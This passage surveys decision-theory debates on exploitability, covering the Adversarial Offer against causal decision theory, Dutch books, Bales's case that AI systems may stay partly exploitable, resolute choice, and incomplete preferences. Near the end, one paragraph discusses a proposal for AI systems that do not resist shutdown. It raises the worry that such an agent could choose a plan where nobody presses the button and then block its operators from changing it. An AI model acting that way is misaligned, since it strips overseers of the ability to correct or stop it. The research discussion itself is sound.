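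An agent that has to settle both choices together can't stay with that plan. Once it expects the $100 to be there, it would rather take both boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong, for $175. But if it leans toward doing that, it no longer expects the $100. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet against the prediction, which is worth $75 on average.

Schwarz also questions why an agent's choices should add up to a good plan. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* argues that an agent controls only what it does now and should treat its own future acts like somebody else's. In the same way, two prisoners who betray each other both do worse than if they had cooperated, but neither could have brought about the better result alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that an agent's view may change when its control changes. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself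 to one box before being examined by the predictor, but would take both boxes afterwards because it no longer has causal control over what is in the opaque box. But in their own case, the agent doesn't undergo a comparable loss of control between Monday and Tuesday.

### Caution about risks and about probabilities

An agent might also decline because it dislikes gambling. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, applies this idea to a related problem, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. If the predictor expected the agent to take a particular box, the whole $100 is in the other one. If the predictor expected the agent to take the envelope, each box holds $50. Ordinary CDT never favours the envelope, because the expected values of the two boxes always add up to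 $100, so at least one is $50 or more.

Solomon's risk-averse agent starts from an option's worst possible result and gives less weight to the chances of doing better, for example by squaring them. Suppose it thinks there is a ½ chance that the predictor predicted it would take the envelope, and a ¼ chance for each of the boxes. A given box then has a ¾ chance of holding at least $50 and a ¼ chance of holding $100. The agent values the box at $50 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = $31.25, so it takes the envelope.

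The same attitude gives some protection in the Adversarial Offer, but a good enough predictor can still exploit the agent. If the agent gives each box a ½ chance of holding the $3, it values a purchase at 0.5² × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and declines. But a seller who is right 90 per cent of the time can afford to replace the $3 with $5. The agent then values a purchase at 0.5² × $5 − $1 = +$0.25, so it buys and loses $0.50 on average.

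Gallow's causal theory has a similar weakness. It compares how much the agent would expect to miss out on by taking each option. In the Frustrater, an agent that takes a box expects to do $40 worse than with the envelope, while one that takes the envelope expects to do only $10 worse than with a box, so the theory favours the envelope. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, double the money in the boxes. An agent that takes the envelope now expects to miss out on $60, so the theory favours a box, even though the predictor is just as likely as before to have left that box empty.

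A different kind of caution works better. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer has little basis for an exact probability that the seller predicted one box rather than the other. Borchert argues that if evidence can be this unspecific, the Frustrater fails as a counterexample to CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer might use several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it.

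If the lowest chance it considers for each box is 25 per cent, it values either purchase at −$0.25 and declines. Because it expects to decline on Tuesday, it has no reason to pay on Monday. Raising the prize doesn't help the seller, because the agent won't buy until the boxes contain more than $4, and at 75 per cent accuracy a seller who puts in more than $4 loses money on average. The protection depends on the agent considering low enough probabilities. If its lowest probability for one box were 40 per cent, it would value that purchase at $0.20 and buy the box.

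This agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. It no longer pays the seller, but it still misses out on the million. No exploiter profits from that, so exploitation gives it no further reason to change.

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this repair only briefly and don't show that it would protect the agent against every other offer. It can also make the agent miss out on gains. An agent with one set of probabilities will always accept one of two complementary bets, where one pays exactly when the other doesn't, but the cautious agent may refuse both. Suppose an honest seller has put $3 in one of two boxes and charges $1 for either. Someone who picked a box at random would gain $0.50 on average, but a buyer who judges each box by its worst case may buy neither.

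### Replacing CDT with EDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and one response they consider is to give up CDT altogether. EDT is the obvious replacement. An EDT agent declines both of the seller's offers and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so it uses much of the channel that a CDT agent ignores.

An agent that moves from causal decision theory (CDT) to evidential decision theory (EDT) has not become a full optimizer, because EDT is also dynamically inconsistent. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Once an EDT agent has seen what the boxes contain, its choice is no longer evidence about their contents, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so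 the agent gets only $1,000. Before looking, the same agent would have paid to commit itself to taking only the second box.

EDT agents can also suffer sure losses. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) constructs a set of bets that an EDT agent accepts and that together guarantee a loss. In Sleeping Beauty problems, an experimenter may wake a sleeper more than once, and she doesn't remember any earlier waking. Conitzer's bookmaker chooses which bet to offer based on the colour of the room she wakes in, which she can also see. She accepts the bets and loses even if she fully understands what the bookmaker is doing.

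Nor do EDT agents always end up richer than causalists. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game that begins with the toss of a fair coin. A player sees how it lands and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has accurately predicted the player's strategy but can't see the coin, hears the announcement and guesses heads or tails. The player receives the following amounts:

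| Coin | Player's choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone chooses Up. After tails, an EDT agent chooses Down because it expects the demon to have predicted this and to guess correctly, in which case the agent gets 44. If it were the type to choose Up after tails too, the demon would learn nothing from hearing "Up" and would guess at random, and the agent would get 34 on average. Since the EDT agent chooses Up only after heads, the demon can always tell how the coin landed. The agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, or 42 on average.

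An agent that follows Gallow's theory chooses Up after tails too. Up is better than Down by 12 if the demon predicted Up, and worse by only 4 if it predicted Down. The demon now has to guess every time, and the agent averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

Neither agent considers the 400 after tails, because by then neither can get it. If the 400 were less than 60, both would choose as before and the EDT agent would do better. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently appeal to their agents getting richer in Newcomb's problem. But this doesn't defend CDT against the Adversarial Offer. The EDT agent in Weatherson's game forgoes a gain of 85 on average but never pays anything, whereas the CDT buyer gives up money it could have kept.

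In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares go further than EDT and defend functional decision theory. On this theory, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent. They acknowledge that a full specification would require an account of what follows from a logically impossible supposition, such as a fixed computation giving a different answer from the one it actually gives. It would also have to define when two algorithms count as similar.

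### A bet on every disagreement

Each patch so far responds to a particular kind of offer. Demski has proposed a more general Dutch book, which would apply whenever a CDT agent's estimate of an act's value differs from EDT's.

Suppose the buyer in the Adversarial Offer thinks it is equally likely to take either box. It values box 1 at +$0.50 by the causal calculation and −$0.25 by the evidential one. Before it chooses, a bookmaker sells it a side bet. If the buyer takes box 1, the bookmaker pays it $0.50 minus its net gain from the box, or the buyer pays the bookmaker if that amount is negative. If it doesn't take box 1, the bet is off. The buyer expects the bet to bring $0.75 if it takes box 1, and it thinks there is a ½ chance that it will. It therefore values the bet at $0.375 and will pay $0.20 for it.

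When it has to choose, the buyer switches to the causal calculation. Box 1 now looks worth exactly $0.50, so the bet looks worthless if the buyer takes box 1, and it is void otherwise. The bookmaker offers $0.10 for the bet, and the buyer sells. The buyer has now lost $0.10 whatever it does about the boxes, and the bookmaker didn't need to predict anything.

The argument assumes that the bet doesn't affect the choice. A reply to Demski's earlier version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, objected that adding the bet could change which act was best. According to the reply, the earlier version worked in problems where each choice makes another look better, as with the two boxes, but not in every problem where the two theories' estimates differ. In the later version, Demski keeps the stakes small so that the bet won't change the decision.

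The argument also requires the agent to be unsure what it will do, so a CDT agent that is certain of its choice can avoid the loss. In Newcomb's problem, CDT and EDT agree on the expected payoff of taking both boxes and disagree only about taking one. If the agent is certain that it will take both, a bet that applies only when it takes one is worthless to it, and the bookmaker can't sell it anything. Demski replies that realistic agents are rarely certain of their own choices, and that CDT is supposed to give good advice to uncertain agents too.

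Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't require the agent to switch to EDT. Demski concludes that the causal and evidential estimates should agree, which an agent might achieve by changing how it works out what its acts would cause. That would be a much broader repair than any of the causalists' patches, but it would still fall short of full optimization. Demski's case for the consistency of EDT covers only problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent actually does. With transparent boxes, the payoff also depends on what the agent would have done if it had seen something else.

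The pressure also depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to perform the act. If the buyer gave itself only a 1 per cent chance of taking box 1, the side bet would be worth less than a cent to it, and the bookmaker could take no more than that. Demski suggests that an agent with limited computing power might reasonably tolerate larger disagreements about acts it is unlikely to perform, and take longer to correct them.

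## The case for no repair: missing exploiters, refused trades and the cost of protection

Every repair takes at least the effort of finding the flaw, and an agent may do better to leave the flaw alone. The philosopher Adam Bales makes this case in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), which Riley Harris summarises for the Global Priorities Institute. Bales disputes the argument that capable AI systems will become immune to money pumps and will therefore act as if they maximised expected utility.

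Bales accepts that developers will work hard to make their systems competent and that the more competent systems will tend to stay in use, so AI systems will probably end up less exploitable than they would otherwise have been. But Bales thinks that complete immunity to exploitation is less valuable than it seems and takes more to achieve, so most systems will stop short of it.

### A board with circular preferences

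Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can give a board circular preferences even if every director's preferences are consistent. In Bales's example, Alice, Bob and Carol are choosing between X, Y and Z. Their rankings are:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

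Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol choose their company's office by majority vote from three buildings, X, Y and Z. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the company is in X, a broker could charge a small fee to move it to Z, another to move it to Y and a third to move it back to X. Each move would pass by two votes to one, and the company would have paid three fees to end up where it started.

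Democracies can cycle in a similar way as governments change, if one prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Bales infers that such exploitability does these institutions little harm in practice, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

This is suggestive evidence at best, as Bales says. A board might be losing money in ways nobody has measured. It might also have a narrow safeguard, such as a rule against reopening a settled question, which would stop the broker but leave the board's preferences just as circular.

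Greater intelligence might even make consistency harder. Bales cites findings that many animals come closer than humans to obeying the axioms of expected utility theory, possibly because a more intelligent agent draws finer distinctions and so has more preferences to keep consistent.

### What an exploiter needs

The directors can be exploited only if there is a broker who knows how they would vote, wants to profit from it and has all three buildings to offer. Bales makes the same point about AI systems. If a system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. If nobody will try to exploit an agent, it gains nothing from being immune.

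Philosophers raised this objection to betting arguments long before anyone applied it to AI. People whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Christensen (1996) reports the common reply that no clever bookmaker both knows our degrees of belief and can force us to bet.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. A bookmaker can sell them a ticket on each for 6, where the winning ticket pays 10. They pay 12 and get 10 back. But if the bookmaker buys the same two tickets from them, the person is certain to gain 2. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, inconsistent beliefs don't in themselves cause losses, because the result depends on who offers to bet with the person and which side of the bets they take.

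An agent can have flaws that no one can exploit. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) proves that an agent who can decline any offer is unexploitable if and only if she underreacts to information. An agent underreacts if her new belief always lies between her old belief and the one the evidence supports, or matches one of them.

For example, suppose she starts with a 50 per cent chance of rain. A good forecaster then gives her news that should move her, with equal probability, to 70 or 30 per cent, but she moves only to 60 or 40. If a ticket that pays 10 for rain costs 6.50, she wrongly refuses it after the 70 per cent news and forgoes an average gain of 0.50. If it costs 3.50, she buys it whatever the news, and pays too much when the chance is really 30 per cent. She then loses 0.50 on average after that news but gains 3.50 on average after the other, and no price makes her lose on average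 across both.

A seller can exploit someone who overreacts and moves to 90 per cent by charging them 8 for a ticket worth 7. Exploiters therefore give people a reason to stop overreacting, but not to stop underreacting, even though the underreactor keeps missing good bets.

### What protection costs and what it leaves open

Consistent preferences protect an agent only against traders who exploit inconsistency. Bales lists other ways to take advantage of someone. Employers can use their economic power, fraudsters can lie, better-informed investors can profit at others' expense, and states can threaten invasion. An exploiter who finds that an AI's preferences are consistent may switch to one of these methods. Developers might therefore have done better to spend their effort on something else, such as teaching the system about financial markets, than on making its preferences consistent. Bales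 acknowledges that this trade-off might disappear if developers had enough resources to do everything.

Checking for inconsistency can also take an enormous amount of computation. In an example from a comment on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an agent sells *n* tickets for 1 each, and each ticket pays *n* + 1 if three stated conditions all hold, such as "it rains, the train is late and the shop is shut". The agent collects *n*, so it loses money if even one ticket pays. It is certain to lose if every possible combination of facts makes at least one ticket pay. Checking whether this is so is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. With only 30 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion combinations.

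An exploiter has the same difficulty finding such a set of bets. Some of the inconsistencies that are hardest to find are therefore also the least likely to attract an exploiter, unless it can build the bets around a problem whose answer it already knows.

Bales thinks it goes too far to say that maximising expected utility is computationally intractable, and therefore impossible for any real system. A system can make the calculation manageable by dividing the world into fewer, coarser possibilities or by approximating, but it then loses detail or accuracy.

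### Catching on and walking away

Even if an exploiter turns up, the agent may notice after a round or two and stop trading. It loses almost nothing this way and can keep its preferences.

How well an agent can limit its losses by catching on depends partly on how fast the exploiter can take its money. *Money pumping*, an essay that relates money pumps to the axioms of expected utility theory, distinguishes strong pumps from weak ones. A strong pump, which circular preferences allow, returns both parties to where they began, so the exploiter can run it again at once. A weak pump, which violations of independence allow, only returns the agent to the position it would have been in without trading, after a lottery has been drawn. The exploiter must then wait for a new lottery before trying again. The victim of a weak pump therefore has longer to catch on and loses less before it does, though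 the pattern of a strong pump is more obvious.

One reply is that other traders can exploit the agent after the first one has gone. If the agent learns only to avoid particular people, each newcomer can collect a round or two of fees, so the agent has to learn to recognise the type of trade.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the number of exploiters depends on the flaw itself. If an agent will voluntarily hand over money, as in the Adversarial Offer, others have an incentive to put it in that situation, and the chance of meeting an exploiter rises as the flaw becomes known. This makes the Adversarial Offer harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, which a causal decision theorist might ignore because nobody is ever likely to face it. The exploiter's profit still has to cover its costs. A seller who makes 25 cents per sale on average needs to find and predict buyers cheaply, which is easier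 if many of them run the same program.

More exploiters do not always mean more losses. The lone trader in Laibson's three-day example made the present-biased agent poorer, but Laibson shows that if traders compete for its business, the agent swaps its 3, 2 and 1 for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, then swaps back and loses nothing. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this for consumers whose preferences add up separately over time, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The worry about exploiters taking turns therefore applies when each has the agent to itself for a while, as in Laibson's pump, where a series of traders each make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

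The protection also weakens when trading is costly. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that sure losses then become plausible, but only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour.

Competition doesn't remove hidden charges either. Laibson describes a $29.99 printer that would use $2,400 of ink over four years at 500 pages a month. Only 3 per cent of printer buyers said they had known the ink price per page when they bought their printer. The others were ignoring one way their choice would cost them money.

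Sellers may have little reason to point this out. Suppose a bank account costs 50 a year to provide, and half the customers fail to foresee 40 in extra fees. Competing banks will charge 30 for the account and make up the difference from the fees. Customers who don't foresee the fees pay 70, while informed customers pay 30 and perhaps spend 5 worth of effort avoiding the fees. A rival with no hidden fees has to charge 50. If it explains the fees to other banks' customers, they will do better to stay and avoid them. Laibson calls this the "curse of education". The exploitation can continue because the victims don't notice it and nobody profits from telling them. Those who do find out need only a narrow patch, which is to avoid the fees.

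### When refusing to trade is no help

Philosophers discuss forced betting, in which a person can't refuse to trade. They must announce odds and accept whatever bets an opponent chooses at those odds. If the opponent is trying to win and plays well, someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60 per cent chance will keep losing. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this is a reason to announce consistent odds, and the person's actual degrees of belief can stay inconsistent. So even unavoidable exploitation may change only what an agent shows to others.

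In other cases, the agent is free to refuse but its own preferences lead it to pay. Gustafsson describes an "upfront" money pump that works on agents who know the whole plan in advance. Suppose Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, starts with A. A trader announces three offers, and the dealings end as soon as Alex accepts one:

1. Alex can pay a dollar to keep A.
2. If Alex refuses, Alex can swap A for B.
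3. If Alex refuses again, Alex can swap A for C.

Alex would accept the third offer, because Alex prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and Alex would take B. The first is a choice between paying a dollar to keep A and ending up with B, so Alex pays. Refusing all three offers would have left Alex with A for nothing. Learning to recognize the scheme after a round or two wouldn't help, because Alex understands the whole sequence before the first offer and pays only in the first round. The buyer who pays 20 cents to cancel the Adversarial Offer is in a similar position, because it pays to avoid its own later choice.

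Refusing trades does not protect an agent from losses caused by its surroundings. Bales mentions that events can lead an agent with inconsistent preferences through a bad series of choices even without an exploiter. The bird that kept attacking its reflection wasted energy, although nobody gained from it. Such losses justify protection only in the situations that produce them.

In Laibson's example, a present-biased agent in an ordinary competitive market starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of consumption on three successive days, and can swap units between days at one for one. It ends up consuming 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six, so no trader has taken anything, but the agent is worse off as judged on each of the three days. On the first day, the extra half unit is worth less to it than the half unit it will lose on the third. On the second day, it consumes the same two units but has less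 left for the third day, when it consumes less.

An agent that foresees this ends up with the same 3, 2 and 1. If it refused to trade on the first day, it would still shift consumption forward on the second and end up with about 2.5, 2.33 and 1.17. By its first-day standards, this is worse than trading straight away. To do better, it would have to refuse on both days, but on the second day it won't want to. Laibson suggests that it could buy a binding contract, but the contract would have to cover unforeseen events, and no third party could be allowed to undo it.

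### When a repair pays for itself

Whether an agent should repair a flaw depends on how much it expects to lose compared with the cost of the repair. Suppose that in each of 100 periods there is a 1 per cent chance that an exploiter turns up and takes 20. The expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × 20 = 20. The agent should therefore pay 5 for a patch that stops these losses, but not 100 for a redesign, even if the redesign removes the flaw completely.

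There is also a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that no exploiter ever turns up. An agent that repairs itself only after a loss might therefore never do so.

The redesign becomes better than doing nothing if the expected loss rises above 100. This happens if the chance of a loss in each period is above 5 per cent, each loss is above 100, or the agent faces the original risk for more than 500 periods. But the redesign also has to be better than the patch. The table shows the total expected cost of each policy over 100 periods, assuming each successful exploit takes 20.

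| Chance of an exploiter per period | Share of losses the patch stops | Do nothing | Patch | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | All | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| 1% | All | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 10% | All | 200 | 5 | 100 |
| 10% | 40% | 200 | 125 | 100 |

At 0.2 per cent, even the patch isn't worth buying. At 10 per cent, the patch is by far the best choice if it works every time. The redesign is the best choice only when exploiters are common and can often get around the patch. These calculations assume that a loss of 20 has no further consequences. If it could bankrupt the agent, paying more for protection would make sense.

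Bales reaches a similar but more general conclusion, that AI systems will be pushed toward avoiding exploitation, especially in situations they are likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. A system that deals mainly with people might become immune to the tricks people can manage but remain vulnerable to other tricks.

This conclusion supports narrow patches to the extent that it predicts protection in some places and not in others. But it doesn't specify what form the protection will take. A system might avoid human tricks through a long list of rules, or through one general method that happens to take fewer resources, like the consistent price list that protected Alice's fruit.

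Copying also changes the calculation for AI systems. If a developer runs 100 copies of a system, each with an expected loss of 20, the total expected loss is 2,000, but the developer may have to pay for the redesign only once. A patch that costs 5 in total is then better than the redesign only if it prevents more than about 95 per cent of the losses.

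## Whether sticking to a plan is protection enough

An agent can try to protect itself from exploitation by making a plan and carrying it out, without changing its preferences. This looks easy enough to be worth doing almost anywhere. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed it in 1990 as *resolute choice*, which means carrying out an earlier plan even when one's present preferences, taken alone, favour departing from it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes McClennen's description of it as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves".

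### Three ways to handle a series of choices

In the earlier example, a trader charges the halving agent 1 to swap its 10 on day 10 for 15 on day 11, then another 1 to swap back.

Each day, a naive agent chooses the plan that looks best, without foreseeing that it will change its mind. A sophisticated agent takes its later choices into account when it plans. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start, as the naive agent does, and then keeps to it.

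| Way of choosing | Day 0 | Day 10 | Payoff minus fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays 1 for the 15, expecting to keep it | Pays 1 to swap back | 8 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees the swap back and declines | Collects the 10 | 10 |
| Resolute | Pays 1 for the 15, planning to keep it | Declines to swap back | 14 |

The resolute agent avoids the sure loss and gets the gain that the sophisticated agent had to give up, without changing how it values the future. But on day 10 it has to turn down 9 in hand for a payoff that it values at 7.5 that day. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* calls the psychological feasibility of this a fundamental problem.

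Resolute choice also takes more computation. A sophisticated agent can begin with its last choice and work backwards, solving each part of the problem separately. A resolute agent can't do this, because the right choice on day 10 depends on the plan it made on day 0. According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, working backwards is at best an auxiliary tool for resolute choice.

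Gustafsson thinks resolute choice loses its appeal once we ask how the agent manages to refuse. Alex, whose preferences among computers A, B and C are circular, paid a dollar to keep A rather than face two later offers. A resolute Alex would plan to refuse every offer and keep A without paying, but would still prefer C when it was offered.

If Alex refuses C anyway, Gustafsson considers the refusal irrational, because Alex's preferences are supposed to cover everything Alex cares about. Alex might instead start to prefer A to C on adopting the plan. That would prevent the exploitation, but Alex would then have given up the circular preferences, which the money pump was meant to show were flawed. Or the plan might leave Alex unable to accept C. In that case Alex had an extra option at the start, to rule out accepting C later, and we could charge enough for that option that Alex wouldn't take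 it.

Revising an agent's preferences removes the source of the exploitation, whereas refusing C against its preference leaves that source in place. Gustafsson objects that such a refusal is irrational, but that doesn't settle whether it works. A machine built to carry out its plans would keep its dollar whether or not doing so was rational.

### An agent torn between an egg and an album

Some agents can keep to a plan without ever acting against a preference. Thornley's example is someone torn between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). This agent prefers A to the egg with a dollar less (A-minus), but has no preference between B and either of them.

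The agent starts with the egg. A trader offers the album for it, and the agent may well accept. The trader then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. The agent may accept this too, since it is torn between keeping the album and having the egg and a dollar less. If it makes both trades, it has the egg again but has lost a dollar.

The agent didn't have to make these trades. It could have kept the album, leaving the trader with an egg instead of the free dollar they wanted. Gustafsson calls a pump like this *non-forcing* and agrees that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, but the agent is still at risk.

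Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent took the album, it turned down the egg. The egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg, so the rule excludes it, and the agent keeps the album. This doesn't go against the agent's preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

Thornley argues that the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could cause a conflict if it excluded Y for being worse than X and left only Z, which is worse than Y. But by transitivity Z would also be worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken X.

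Thornley uses this agent against a claim that many writers on AI safety had treated as proved. They cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, as Alice did with her fruit. Thornley concluded that none of the theorems shows this. Leonard Savage's theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, identifies which preferences fit a utility function and isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorems are about losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The closest is the complete class theorem, by which a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some suitable assignment of probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

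That leaves money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions that one can reject. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the usual versions of independence all rely on completeness, so Thornley's rule threatens them too. The argument against circular preferences doesn't rely on completeness. If Alex has circular preferences, Alex can't follow Thornley's rule without acting against one of them, and a trader can still exploit Alex if Alex won't do that.

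### What Petersen proved

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this idea into theorems. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. The agent finds the plans that are acceptable to it now, rules out any that were worse than an alternative at an earlier stage, and picks from the rest. After taking the album, it finds both keeping the album and buying back the egg acceptable. But buying back the egg was worse than never trading it away, so the agent keeps the album.

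The agent's preferences can be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Petersen also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities and unchanging preferences, and that it faces a finite series of choices.

Under these conditions, even an agent with no foresight can't be forced into a loss when outcomes are certain. An agent that looks ahead and follows Petersen's rule also never ends up with something worse than another outcome it could have planned for. The result extends to uncertain outcomes if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes breaks that condition, because the predictor fills the second box according to what the agent would do on seeing it.

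For cases like that, Petersen proves a similar result for sophisticated agents. The result covers only feasible plans, so an agent that knows it would take both boxes can't rely on a plan to leave the $1,000 behind. The theorem shows that gaps in the agent's preferences don't make it do worse, but it can still miss out on the million for other reasons.

### A dollar that is already gone

Gustafsson's main objection is that Thornley's rule makes the agent's choice depend on options it no longer has. When the trader offers the egg back for a dollar, the agent can no longer have the egg for nothing. Gustafsson treats that lost option as a sunk cost and holds that a choice should depend only on the options still available. The agent is torn between the two that remain, so on this view either would be a reasonable choice.

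On this view the mistake was the first trade. It could lead to something worse than the egg and couldn't lead to anything the agent preferred to the egg, so a cautious agent would have declined. This caution defeats the simple pump, but Gustafsson has another that turns it against the agent. Suppose the agent has the egg and knows that a trader will make these offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

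1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Pay $1 and swap the egg for the album.

If the cautious agent refuses all four offers, it keeps the egg for nothing. But it reasons backward from the last offer. At the fourth offer it would be torn, so it might pay $1 for the album. Refusing the third offer might therefore get it the album at a worse price and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between the egg at a cost of $2 and the album, and it might take either. Refusing the first offer could leave it with the egg at a cost of $2 and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the egg at a cost of $1, so it accepts the first offer and pays the dollar.

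Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has refused to pay $1 for the egg won't pay $2 for it, and an agent that has refused the album for nothing won't pay $1 for it. So an agent that refuses the first offer will end up with either the album or the egg without paying anything. Gustafsson accepts that a requirement to keep to one's plan unless one prefers not to would block this pump, but argues that there is no such requirement and that nothing about the agent's situation at the fourth offer makes it irrational to pay for the album.

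That may well be right, but the rule still protects the agent. An agent can have a habit that isn't rationally required, and if it knows about the habit, it can rely on it when looking ahead. Gustafsson argues that the first trade in the simple pump would be irrational even for an agent certain that it would keep the album afterwards. This is hard to accept, because such an agent expects to end up with the album and doesn't prefer the egg to it.

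Gustafsson's arguments concern what rationality requires in every possible situation, however unlikely. They aren't meant to show that incomplete preferences have bad effects, which is the question that matters here. A developer who wants a system that won't lose money can build in the rule. An agent that discovers the rule for itself has a good reason to adopt it and no preference against doing so.

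### Whether the gap is still there

A more troubling objection is that the rule protects the agent by getting rid of its gap. Once the agent has swapped the egg for the album, it will always refuse to pay a dollar to swap back. Someone who watched only that choice might conclude that it preferred the album. As the agent makes more trades, the rule might determine more of its choices, until it acts like an agent with complete preferences.

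Planning can have this effect before the agent makes any trades. Suppose a coin toss will give it either the egg or the album. It can then swap whichever it gets for the other item plus a dollar, but it is torn about both swaps. If it plans to decline both, it has an even chance of ending up with the egg or the album. If it plans to accept both, it has the same chance plus a dollar either way, which is plainly better.

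Thornley's rule allows an agent to forgo this gain, because an agent that declines whichever swap it is offered hasn't chosen anything worse than what it turned down. A resolute agent that settles its whole plan before the toss avoids the mistake and has three plans left. It can accept whichever swap it is offered, as someone would who valued the egg and the album equally. It can also arrange always to end up with the album, as someone would who preferred albums, or always to end up with the egg. Whichever plan it picks, its behaviour fits a complete set of preferences.

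John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, makes a general form of this objection in a comment on Petersen's essay. He argues that the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the outset, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In his view, the gap in the agent's preferences has been filled from the start.

Petersen replies that an agent can choose something its preferences don't require. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and sets off toward the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it doesn't follow that the mule prefers hay, because it might go for the water if given the same choice tomorrow. So the gap in an agent's preferences could show up across many fresh starts, or across copies of the agent, even if no single run reveals it.

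Agents can also meet options they had never thought of. Petersen concedes that the rule may then force an agent's choice between options it can't compare, as when the offer to sell back the egg comes as a surprise. But if no new options appear, the agent can still choose any of the outcomes that were acceptable at first. If new ones do appear, it can still choose among options that it can't compare with each other and that are not worse than anything else.

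Petersen also proves that at least one option from each "comparability class" always remains open. The agent can compare any two options in the same class, but no two options from different classes. This result doesn't fit the egg and the album very well. Most people who are torn between them would take the egg if it came with a million dollars. They can compare the egg plus a million with both the egg and the album, but they can't compare the egg with the album, so the options don't divide into separate classes.

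The disagreement matters to Petersen and Wentworth because of a proposal by Thornley for AI systems that don't resist being switched off. Such a system would have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, so it would have no reason to use resources to influence its shutdown button. Wentworth worried that it might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from changing that. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal has further requirements meant to prevent this, but had not yet worked out formally how they combine with Dynamic Strong Maximality.

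Even if the gap survives, the agent can keep it only by remembering the options it has turned down, although it can forget any option that was worse than another it also refused. An agent with complete, consistent preferences needs no such record, just as Alice needed only one price list for her fruit. A developer or a selection process that favours simple designs might therefore fill in the gap even though no exploiter could profit from it.

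### Binding oneself in advance

An agent that doubts it will stick to a plan could try to bind itself irrevocably. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision theory leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the theory.

In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, first a half, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. No single piece makes the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many, so under standard decision theory she should accept each one, and she ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she could stop after a hundred pieces and have nearly the whole apple.

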